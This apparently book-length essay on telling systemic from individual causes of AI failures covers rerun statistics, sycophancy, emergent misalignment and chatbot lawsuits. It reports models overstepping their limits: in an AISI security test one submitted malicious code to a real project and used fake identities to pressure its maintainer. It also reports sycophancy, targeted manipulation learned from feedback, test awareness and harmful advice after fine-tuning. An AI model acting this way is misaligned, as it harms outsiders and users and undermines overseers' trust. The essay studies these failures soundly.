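A more basic limitation is that a chart without alarms does not show that the system is working well. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, who developed Shewhart's ideas, demonstrated this with a box of beads, a fifth of them red. Volunteers playing factory workers dipped a paddle with 50 holes into the box and tried to bring out only white beads. They brought out 10 red ones on average, but sometimes 6 or 15. Deming, playing the manager, praised the workers who had few and scolded the ones who had many. The control limits for this process are about 1.5 and 18.5, so none of these counts would set off an alarm. Yet every red bead came from the box management had supplied,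 and the workers could do nothing about it.

Shewhart and Deming argued that a steady rate of defects comes from the system, and that only people who can change the system can lower the rate. Deming guessed, from experience rather than a count, that 94 per cent of troubles came from the system.

A chatbot that invents 20 court cases a week, every week for two years, will never trigger an alarm. The chart can show that a cause has appeared or grown, but it can't reveal one that was there from the start, because the average already includes its effects. Rose's researchers couldn't detect the effect of smoking for a similar reason, since everyone in the country smoked.

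### Seven outages in a week

In November 2026, a run of technology failures led many people to suspect a hidden connection. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists seven failures between 11 and 17 November, most with a stated cause.

| Date | Outage | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft email and workplace tools | A "latent defect" in a network fix that Microsoft had begun to install in the summer |
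| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration; longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A failure of its own systems |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple's music, app and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott's website and app | A technical issue |
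| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA), a classified network | Scheduled maintenance |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

Whether seven outages in a week is unusual depends on the normal rate, and nobody has published one for outages of this kind. If two a week is normal, seven or more would occur in about one week in 220, or once in four years. If four a week is normal, that would happen in about one week in nine. The count also depends on which problems get included. A hotel chain's sign-in problem might go unmentioned in a quiet month but become part of a national story after a nationwide grounding of flights.

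The denial of a link does not rule out a shared cause. Even if none of the seven outages led to another and no attacker was behind them, some background condition could be making all outages more frequent. One possibility is the rush to repair software flaws that AI tools have uncovered, since hurried repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on repairs that followed an October alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

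On the public record, this explains one of the seven outages. Microsoft's faulty fix dates from the summer, before the PHP alert, and the company said that AI had not caused its outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note, however, that Microsoft did not specify what the fix was for. A proper test would compare outages at organisations that had many urgent repairs to make with those at organisations that had few. Until somebody does that, the cluster is a good enough reason to look for a shared cause, but it is weak evidence that one exists.

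### How much agreement between models is too much

Investigators face a similar difficulty when several AI models make the same mistake. As in the hiring study, they need a null model.

Besides their experiment with résumés, Kim and colleagues analysed two public collections of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The Helm collection has 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the Hugging Face collection has 349 models and 12,032 questions. Two good models agree on most questions just by being right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would choose the same one a third of the time. The actual models did so 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models gave the same wrong answer 42.3 per cent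 of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent expected from random choice.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies made them. If that pattern is real, using a second leading model to check the first is less of a safeguard than it seems. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

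Random choice is a doubtful baseline, though, because wrong options are seldom equally tempting. People who don't know the capital of Australia are much likelier to say Sydney than Hobart. Suppose every model that errs picks the most tempting wrong option 75 per cent of the time and each of the other two 12.5 per cent of the time, independently of all other models. Two such models would coincide with probability

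0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² ≈ 0.59,

which is almost exactly the Helm figure, without any connection between the models beyond the question itself.

Jo and colleagues put this idea into the null model. One of them, Nikhil Garg, had also worked on the earlier study. They borrowed a formula from educational testing, in which the chance that model *j* gets item *i* right is

Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ).

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, *a*ᵢ is how strongly ability matters for that item, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers treated each answer option as a separate item, so the formula can allow for a wrong option that models choose unusually often. They then measured how much correlation between the models' results the formula left unexplained. The models looked strongly correlated when the researchers left out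 *d*ᵢ, but including it shrank the unexplained correlation substantially and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

This does not show that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the same answers. An item that nearly every model gets wrong counts as difficult, whether it is difficult in itself or the models all learned the same misconception from the same web pages.

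In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably share designs and training data, and found almost no excess agreement. The formula had explained the agreement away by classing most questions as very easy or very hard. When every model in a sample shares a trait, its effects can look like properties of the questions. The similarity among OpenAI's models became visible as the researchers added models from other companies. Likewise, 40 *random forests*, a simpler kind of prediction program, looked independent of one another until the researchers added programs of other types.

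Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern. With three models, for example, the null model can give each question one of 2³ = 8 hidden labels that record which models will get it right. The label determines each model's result, so there is no agreement left for a connection between the models to explain. The null model would therefore fit perfectly even if the three models were copies of one program.

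So an analyst has to decide in advance what the null model may explain, and why. Jo and colleagues applied a version of the formula with two kinds of ability to the Hugging Face data, and it separated the models into two clusters. These clusters matched the models' developers and families, but not their overall accuracy or types of question such as mathematics and reading. The researchers conclude that some real monoculture exists in this data. For Helm, they could not tell whether the models are independent or too alike for the method to work.

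Their title calls monoculture subjective, which seems slightly too strong. As with Garfinkel's exam, the analyst chooses the question, but the answer is then a matter of fact. Someone who asks a second chatbot for a second opinion needs to know how often both are wrong in the same way, so the relevant figure is the raw 60 per cent, whatever produced it. A regulator deciding whether to require more varied training data needs to know how much of the agreement would remain after that change. The regulator's null model should therefore include difficulty, to the extent that it comes from the questions and not from the training data.

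### Running the same task again

An investigator can sometimes run the substitution test directly on a model, without arguing about baselines. In a *rerun*, the investigator gives the model the inputs from an incident again, either unchanged or with one factor altered, such as the user's wording, the deployer's instructions or the model version.

Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a dangerous one the next. A single rerun therefore proves little, and it is easy to read too much into even a long run of good answers.

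Suppose an investigator reruns a conversation 300 times and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. By the usual statistical convention, the investigator can rule out rates above about 1 per cent, but not lower ones. A rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar conversations. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 1,000, and the investigator would have about a three in four chance of seeing no failure in 300 reruns.

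A convenient approximation is that after *n* clean runs the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

| Reruns without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Failures in a million similar uses, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be zero, but a few hundred tests cannot establish that a failure is rare enough for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Nor do they show that a user who suffers the failure did something odd.

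The arithmetic assumes that the reruns are independent and resemble real use. If an investigator tries 100 situations three times each, and the failure depends mostly on the situation, the 300 runs provide little more information than 100 independent runs would, and the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

### The July 2026 security test

Incident 1633 is one of the few AI incidents that investigators have both counted and rerun. It arose when the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, set agents a common kind of security exercise, finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting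 real-world harm.

Several features of the test made this possible. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the exercise had no solution within its intended limits. The institute also had no live monitoring designed for the test, and noticed only when its general security system flagged unusual traffic. AISI accepted that its choices "enabled the behaviour" to some degree.

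The settings cannot be the whole explanation, because other models faced them too. AISI had a total to compare the incidents against, which the public archives lack. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Mythos 5 acted outside the limits in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. Mythos 5 also acted outside the limits in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

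If the runs were independent and the two models equally prone to this, a gap as large as 9 in 43 against 1 in 35 would arise less than 2 per cent of the time. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts online, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. A failure in one run could therefore make failures in other runs more likely.

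Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of nine runs in 43 and also mentions the open internet and the disabled safeguards. But the company did not attribute everything to the test's settings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

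### What the reruns changed

AISI's researchers then reran the incident without a connection to the real internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They started each replay just before the model submitted its code. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary. The researchers edited that summary, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. The model then carried on, with another program supplying realistic responses to its actions. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of information.

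Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 statements added. But when asked directly, it answered more often than not, after about four statements, that the attack would harm a real person and lay outside the exercise. Asking a model whether an action is acceptable is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it does.

An explicit prohibition had a much larger effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues reasonably find it concerning that the number was not zero. The drop from 25 to 3 also suggests that the missing instruction was an important part of the cause in July. With only 25 replays, the true rate with the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

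Replacing the model also changed the result. Across the ten models in these replays, the attack continued in 42 per cent of runs, but it continued in none of the runs with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. The incident belongs in the top left cell of the substitution table, where both the agent and its setting matter.

To find out whether the problem went beyond one exercise, the researchers generated 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them. The figures below are for the most serious stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

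| Model | Runs | Share that reached the most serious stage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Six of the eight models, from two companies, did this at least once, so the cause is wider than one model's parameters. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours convenient conclusions by rewarding models for completing tasks. For example, Mythos 5 often treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was fictional, although many real programmers use them. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured carrying on. The researchers admit that their evidence for the role of training is indirect, since they do not know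 how the companies trained the models.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, the two zeros at the bottom, differed in their written reasoning. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly referred to harm or to the limits of the exercise. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, so an easier target might have produced a different figure. The difference between no failures in 300 runs for Opus 5.5 and one in 300 for Mythos 5.1 could easily be due to chance.

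### Where reruns mislead

A model may behave differently because it recognises a test. In only 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the scenario was a test of its conduct. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and they also had far lower failure rates. Those lower rates may come from better training, better recognition of tests, or both. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit training, and their data cannot settle the question.

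Recognising a simulation can also push the rate up. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described the responses to its actions as fabricated. It might have been more careful if the responses had seemed real, so its 32 per cent rate may overstate what would happen in real use. The researchers reasonably reply that the actions were outside its instructions even in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5's output had wrongly described real people as simulated, so such descriptions are weak evidence that a model would behave better in real use.

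Reruns also lose context. In the original test in July, Mythos 5 worked from a summary it had written, which misleadingly used words such as "persona" for real people. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones before their replays, which made the comparison cleaner but removed something that may have affected the original result. An investigator who has only a user's screenshot has much less context, since the screenshot will not show the deployer's hidden instructions or anything the product had stored from earlier conversations.

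Technical limits can distort a comparison between models too. Opus 4.8 wrote much longer reasoning than the others, and in 153 of its 200 runs it ran out of room before the scenario ended. Its 8 per cent might have been higher if it had finished them. The researchers also used Opus 5, one of the models under test, to play the other side of each scenario and classify the results. Kim and colleagues' findings about judges suggest that Opus 5 might overlook the kinds of failure it is prone to itself, though recognising an attempted attack is easier than marking a hard exam question.

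Finally, the system may have changed since the incident. Companies update models, filters and hidden instructions, sometimes under the same product name, so a rerun that finds no fault may only mean that the fault has since been fixed. Running the old version too would distinguish a repaired fault from one that never existed, but an outsider can do that only if the developer still has the old version and allows access. AISI's reruns had a related limitation, because the institute had switched off the developers' filters, as in the original test. The 60 per cent for Mythos 5 therefore applies to a configuration that ordinary customers could not buy.

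## How learning from data blurs the line

TUI's software counted every "Miss" as a child because someone had written that rule into it. An engineer could find and read the rule, which always gave the same result for every passenger with that title. Passengers did not change the rule by flying, and the airline could correct it without changing how the software treated anyone else. This made it easy to distinguish the airline's settings from the passengers' conduct.

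A model that learns from data differs on all of these points, so the five levels at which a failure can originate are harder to separate.

### One bad answer can be luck, a tendency or both

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats a language model as a conditional distribution, π(*y* | *x*), which gives the probability of each response *y* to a prompt *x*. Billions of parameters jointly determine these probabilities. An engineer who inspects the model after a dangerous answer will usually find only that the answer had some probability, not a line of code that produced it.

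Suppose two models each give dangerous answers to 1 per cent of medical questions. Model A has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any question, while Model B always fails on one question in 100 and never on the others. Their incident counts would look the same, but if an investigator reran one failed question 100 times, Model A would fail about once and Model B 100 times. The person Model A harmed was unlucky, but anyone who asks Model B the same question will get the same bad answer.

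In both cases the 1 per cent comes from the model, so neither failure is just the user's own trouble, though a rerun of Model A without the failure could make it look that way. An absurd answer in a widely shared screenshot can look typical of a model that would give it only once in ten million tries. Running the same prompt repeatedly shows how much chance was involved, and running many different prompts shows how general the tendency is.

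### The user's words are part of the cause

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. Shapira and colleagues define it as agreement with a false belief that the prompt conveys. A user may state the belief outright or imply it, as in "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" Under this definition, a model can be sycophantic only when the user's prompt supplies a false belief.

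Here are some invented failure rates for two models, each answering the same question in two wordings.

| | Neutral wording | Wording that states a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 5% | 40% |
| **Model B** | 5% | 8% |

An investigator who tested only Model A would find that neutral wording prevents most failures, and might tell users to phrase their questions better. One who tested both models with only the wording that states a belief would find that changing the model prevents most failures, and might blame the developer. In the full table, stating a belief raises the failure rate by 35 percentage points in Model A and by 3 in Model B. The 32-point difference arises only when that wording is used with Model A, and no calculation can divide it between the wording and the model.

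People often say what they think when they ask a question, so wording a question that way is seldom just one user's mistake. But a user can spend an hour pushing a chatbot towards an outrageous reply and publish only the last message, which makes something one person caused look like a general fault. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the whole conversation and then has to vary the wording and the model together.

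### Ratings that changed everyone's chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI made such updates in two main steps. It first trained the model on examples of ideal responses. It then used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes responses, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combined several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it.

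The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

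OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was also badly suited to finding the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training has made a model better at winning approval, we would expect high ratings whether or not its advice has improved.

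The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before a release and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block one.

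Each person who pressed thumbs-up was judging one answer, not voting for a more flattering chatbot. But OpenAI pooled the ratings in training, and they helped change the model's parameters for everyone, including people who had never rated anything. In Haslanger's example of the pay gap, Lisa and her neighbours affect one another in a similar way, because employers respond to the combined effect of their separate decisions. The difference is that OpenAI chose to collect the ratings and decided how much they should count.

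Learning from data can make a public issue look like many personal troubles. Someone whom ChatGPT encouraged to quit a job that weekend had no reason to suspect an update, because OpenAI had not announced it in advance. Comparing notes with other users would not have helped much, because they were all on the same version. Giving the same prompts to the model before and after the update would show that the update mattered, but not which part of it did. To find that out, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time.

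### How a slight preference becomes a strong tendency

Shapira and colleagues show why a small bias in ratings can have a large effect. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, the trained model's distribution is

π_new(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_old(*y* | *x*) × e^(*βr*(*x*, *y*)).

Here *r* is the reward for the response, and *β* measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. Responses with higher rewards become more likely, but only in proportion to how likely they already were.

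Suppose raters choose between an answer that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it, and they prefer the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, a common method of turning such choices into rewards, gives the agreeing answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the old model agreed 20 per cent of the time, its odds of agreeing were 1 to 4. With *β* = 10, training multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, so the new model agrees 65 per cent of the time. A model that never agreed with the belief would not change, because its odds of agreeing would be zero and would stay zero when multiplied.

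It is less clear whether real raters prefer more agreeable responses. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of people's choices between responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, but in all three the most common result was a tie. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right. They conclude that this weakens the simple story that people teach models to flatter them.

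A version of the simple story is still consistent with these figures, though the story does look too simple. As the calculation above shows, a weak preference can be enough. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, the difference rose to 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study their values, it was −2.3 points for the same kind of claim. Thumbs-up ratings probably resemble the Chatbot Arena data more than the Community Alignment data, though neither is ChatGPT's own data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that ratings from users who are mostly right could still teach a model a general link between agreement and reward.

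Automated ratings may also be a source of inappropriate agreement. In another experiment, the researchers had an automated judge reward a small model for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than when they instructed the judge to de-emphasize those values. They had chosen the values because they expected this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

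Training on feedback can also affect only some users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, 2 per cent of these users were described as gullible or overdependent, and they rated the model highly when it encouraged harmful habits. The trained model encouraged such habits in those users and gave the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

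Replacing the harmed user with an ordinary one would wrongly make this look like a personal trouble, as it would with the camera system that fails for dark-skinned people. The investigator has to keep the vulnerable user and replace the model with its version from before that training. Williams and colleagues used no real users, so their result is a reason to look for such targeting in commercial chatbots, but it doesn't show how common it is.

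### Small changes with wide effects

Training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others, because the model's parameters contribute to its answers on every subject. Changing a line of a conventional program can also cause a fault far from that line, but programmers limit this by dividing the program into parts.

ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality provides a harmless example. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. Per response, goblins came up nearly 80 times as often as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. Someone comparing ChatGPT's settings would reasonably have blamed the personality's hidden instructions, which called for playful language.

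The instructions were only part of the cause. The fault also lay in training, where OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. It applied those rewards only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as goblins became more common in those responses, they also became more common, by nearly the same proportion, in responses without the instructions. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more often than the model before it.

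*Emergent misalignment* is a more serious version of the same problem. It arises from *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, often to adapt it to one task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including instructions for users to electrocute themselves and arguments for wiping out humanity.

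*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. The lower figure is the better guide to how general the change was. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the same insecure code mostly did not have it either when the requests presented the code as material for a security course. The code alone therefore cannot explain the change.

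In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and personal finance. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice and asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the training examples were incorrect, while with code it took three-quarters.

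Suppose a garage fine-tunes a chatbot on repair advice that nobody has checked. The chatbot gives one customer dangerous instructions about brakes and encourages another, who asked about money, to commit fraud. Their complaints would look like unrelated troubles, though they have a common cause.

### How general emergent misalignment is

Later experiments give reason to doubt that every strange answer comes from a hidden general change. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code. They trained each model twice with different *random seeds*, which set the random choices made during training. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and three did in only one.

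Chance can affect a model's training as well as its individual responses. A user who gets an unlucky response may get a good one by asking again, but an unlucky training run is a shared cause because it affects everybody who uses the resulting model.

In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, the researchers could have prevented it by stopping early and still kept at least 90 per cent of the skill they were training. But training on reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models they tested, and stopping early did not prevent it without a larger loss of skill, perhaps because the advice was much closer to the test's questions about harm.

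Results can also depend on details that seem irrelevant. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a similarly fast recovery in a model trained on risky financial advice, and the recovered model resisted a second round of bad training. But their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round worked. These experiments make fast recoveries look less dependable, but they used one 14-billion-parameter model, so they do not overturn Wang and colleagues' result for GPT-4o.

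A fine-tuned model may also give bad answers because it has become less capable, which needs a different remedy. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, designed a test to separate these possibilities. They compared eight models before and after fine-tuning on 13 sets of bad examples, using prompts outside the training subject. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. They took ten responses to each open-ended prompt and measured capability, refusals and eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy.

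The control models showed almost no misalignment, so the prompts alone did not cause the bad answers. The researchers also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Two products with equal incident rates may therefore have different faults, and a remedy for one may not work on the other.

A misaligned model may have something like a faulty part after all. Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million patterns and found ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. One was most active on text that quoted morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a similar experiment in which blocking a small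 set of patterns during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. However, editing the parameters afterwards did not remove the tendency. Investigators can find the pattern of activity, but many parameters produce it together, so it is harder to remove than TUI's rule.

Researchers still disagree about why the patterns spread. On one account, bad examples strengthen a type of character that the model already learned to imitate from its original training text. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for less human-like explanations, based on how models generalise from their training data. Ross pointed out that an investigator can establish a cause without knowing the steps between it and its effect. In this case, the investigator can compare the model before and after fine-tuning, using a suitable control.

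### Memory gives each user a different system

Many chatbots keep a *memory*, a stored profile or record of earlier conversations that the product adds to the user's prompt. So when two people type the same question into the same version of a chatbot, the model may be responding to different inputs.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how a user's history affects sycophancy. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, then asked five models for personal advice with and without the students' histories. Adding a memory profile raised sycophancy by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama's sycophancy rose by 25 per cent when it had the full conversations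 instead.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller but broader effect. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented person also raised it, while a long piece of impersonal analysis lowered it slightly. So part of the effect may come from any personal material in the prompt, even if it isn't about the person asking. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

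Personalisation can lead an investigator to underestimate or overestimate how many people a fault affects. If a user reports a bad answer and the investigator repeats the question from a new account, the answer may be fine, and the problem will seem peculiar to that user. But if the investigator reproduces the fault only in the user's own account, it would be wrong to assume that millions of others have the same problem, because the user's history might be very unusual.

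Changing the memory separately from the question helps to resolve this. Each comparison below needs many runs, for the same reason any rerun does.

| Rerun of the failed question | If the failure continues | If the failure stops |
|---|---|---|
| With no memory | The memory is not needed for the failure | The memory contributes |
| With another user's memory | Other personal material may be enough | Something in this user's history matters |
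| With the same memory and another model | The question or memory may mislead models in general | The original model contributes |

Researchers can test whether the problem is widespread by comparing each user's results with and without that user's memory, as Jain and colleagues did. The users need not be alike, because each is compared only with themselves. If memory makes the answers worse for most users, the way the product uses memory is a shared cause, even though no two users have the same profile.

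### The comparison with older software and medicines

A sceptic could reply that investigators have long dealt with faults like these. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only when an operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly. The manufacturer could not reproduce it at first, but a hospital physicist and the operator did by repeating the entries until the machine failed again. The operator's typing was part of the cause, but the fault was in software that the machines shared.

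Medicines are an even closer comparison. Nobody can look inside a tablet and find the part that gives one patient in a thousand a rash. Grapefruit juice raises the level of some cholesterol drugs in the blood, so the two can do harm together. Patients also differ in their genes, other illnesses and what else they take. Randomised trials can still measure a drug's average effect by comparing large groups, without predicting what will happen to each patient.

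The sceptic is right that repeated trials, control groups and before-and-after comparisons work for trained models too. AI investigators can also give a model the same conversation a thousand times from the same starting point, which doctors can't do with a patient who has already taken a drug.

Chatbots also differ from medicines in other ways that weaken the comparison. Users' ratings can change the next version of a chatbot, whereas a medicine's ingredients stay the same however much patients like it. A doctor can also usually find out which drug and dose a patient took, but someone investigating a chatbot's answer often depends on the company for the equivalent record, including what the chatbot had stored about the user that day.

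OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins shows how much access can matter. An outsider with a ChatGPT account could have counted goblins but not seen the training rewards. OpenAI's staff could compare responses to the same training tasks with and without creature words, and they found that the Nerdy reward tended to favour the creature versions in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked. Even with this access, they found the cause only after GPT-5.5 was already in training, having first clearly noticed the habit in November 2025.

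## Chatbots and users in mental-health crises

Personal and shared causes are hardest to separate when a user was already ill or becoming ill before the harm. Someone who is losing touch with reality is likely to give a chatbot strange prompts and may return to it for hours every night. If the chatbot agrees with him and he later comes to harm, the company can attribute the harm to his illness when his family blames the chatbot's replies.

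Several people have died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and one man killed his mother and then himself. Doctors have treated others for delusions that a chatbot had apparently endorsed. Families, former patients and state governments are suing, mostly over ChatGPT.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the related suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, under both negligence and strict liability. Under strict liability, the parents don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they do have to prove that a defect contributed to the death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains their argument that ChatGPT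 was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) quotes their description of the death as the "predictable result of deliberate design choices".

He died nearly two weeks before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' case concerns an earlier version of the model.

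According to the complaint described in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025), the boy mentioned suicide 213 times, the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages. The counts of mentions are hard to interpret, because a reply urging someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide. The number of flags is more informative. If it is accurate, OpenAI's software detected signs of danger hundreds of times, and the conversations continued.

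Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's November 2025 response that the full chat history shows the teenager's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports the company's claim that his misuse of ChatGPT, including unauthorised and unforeseeable use, had wholly or partly caused the harm.

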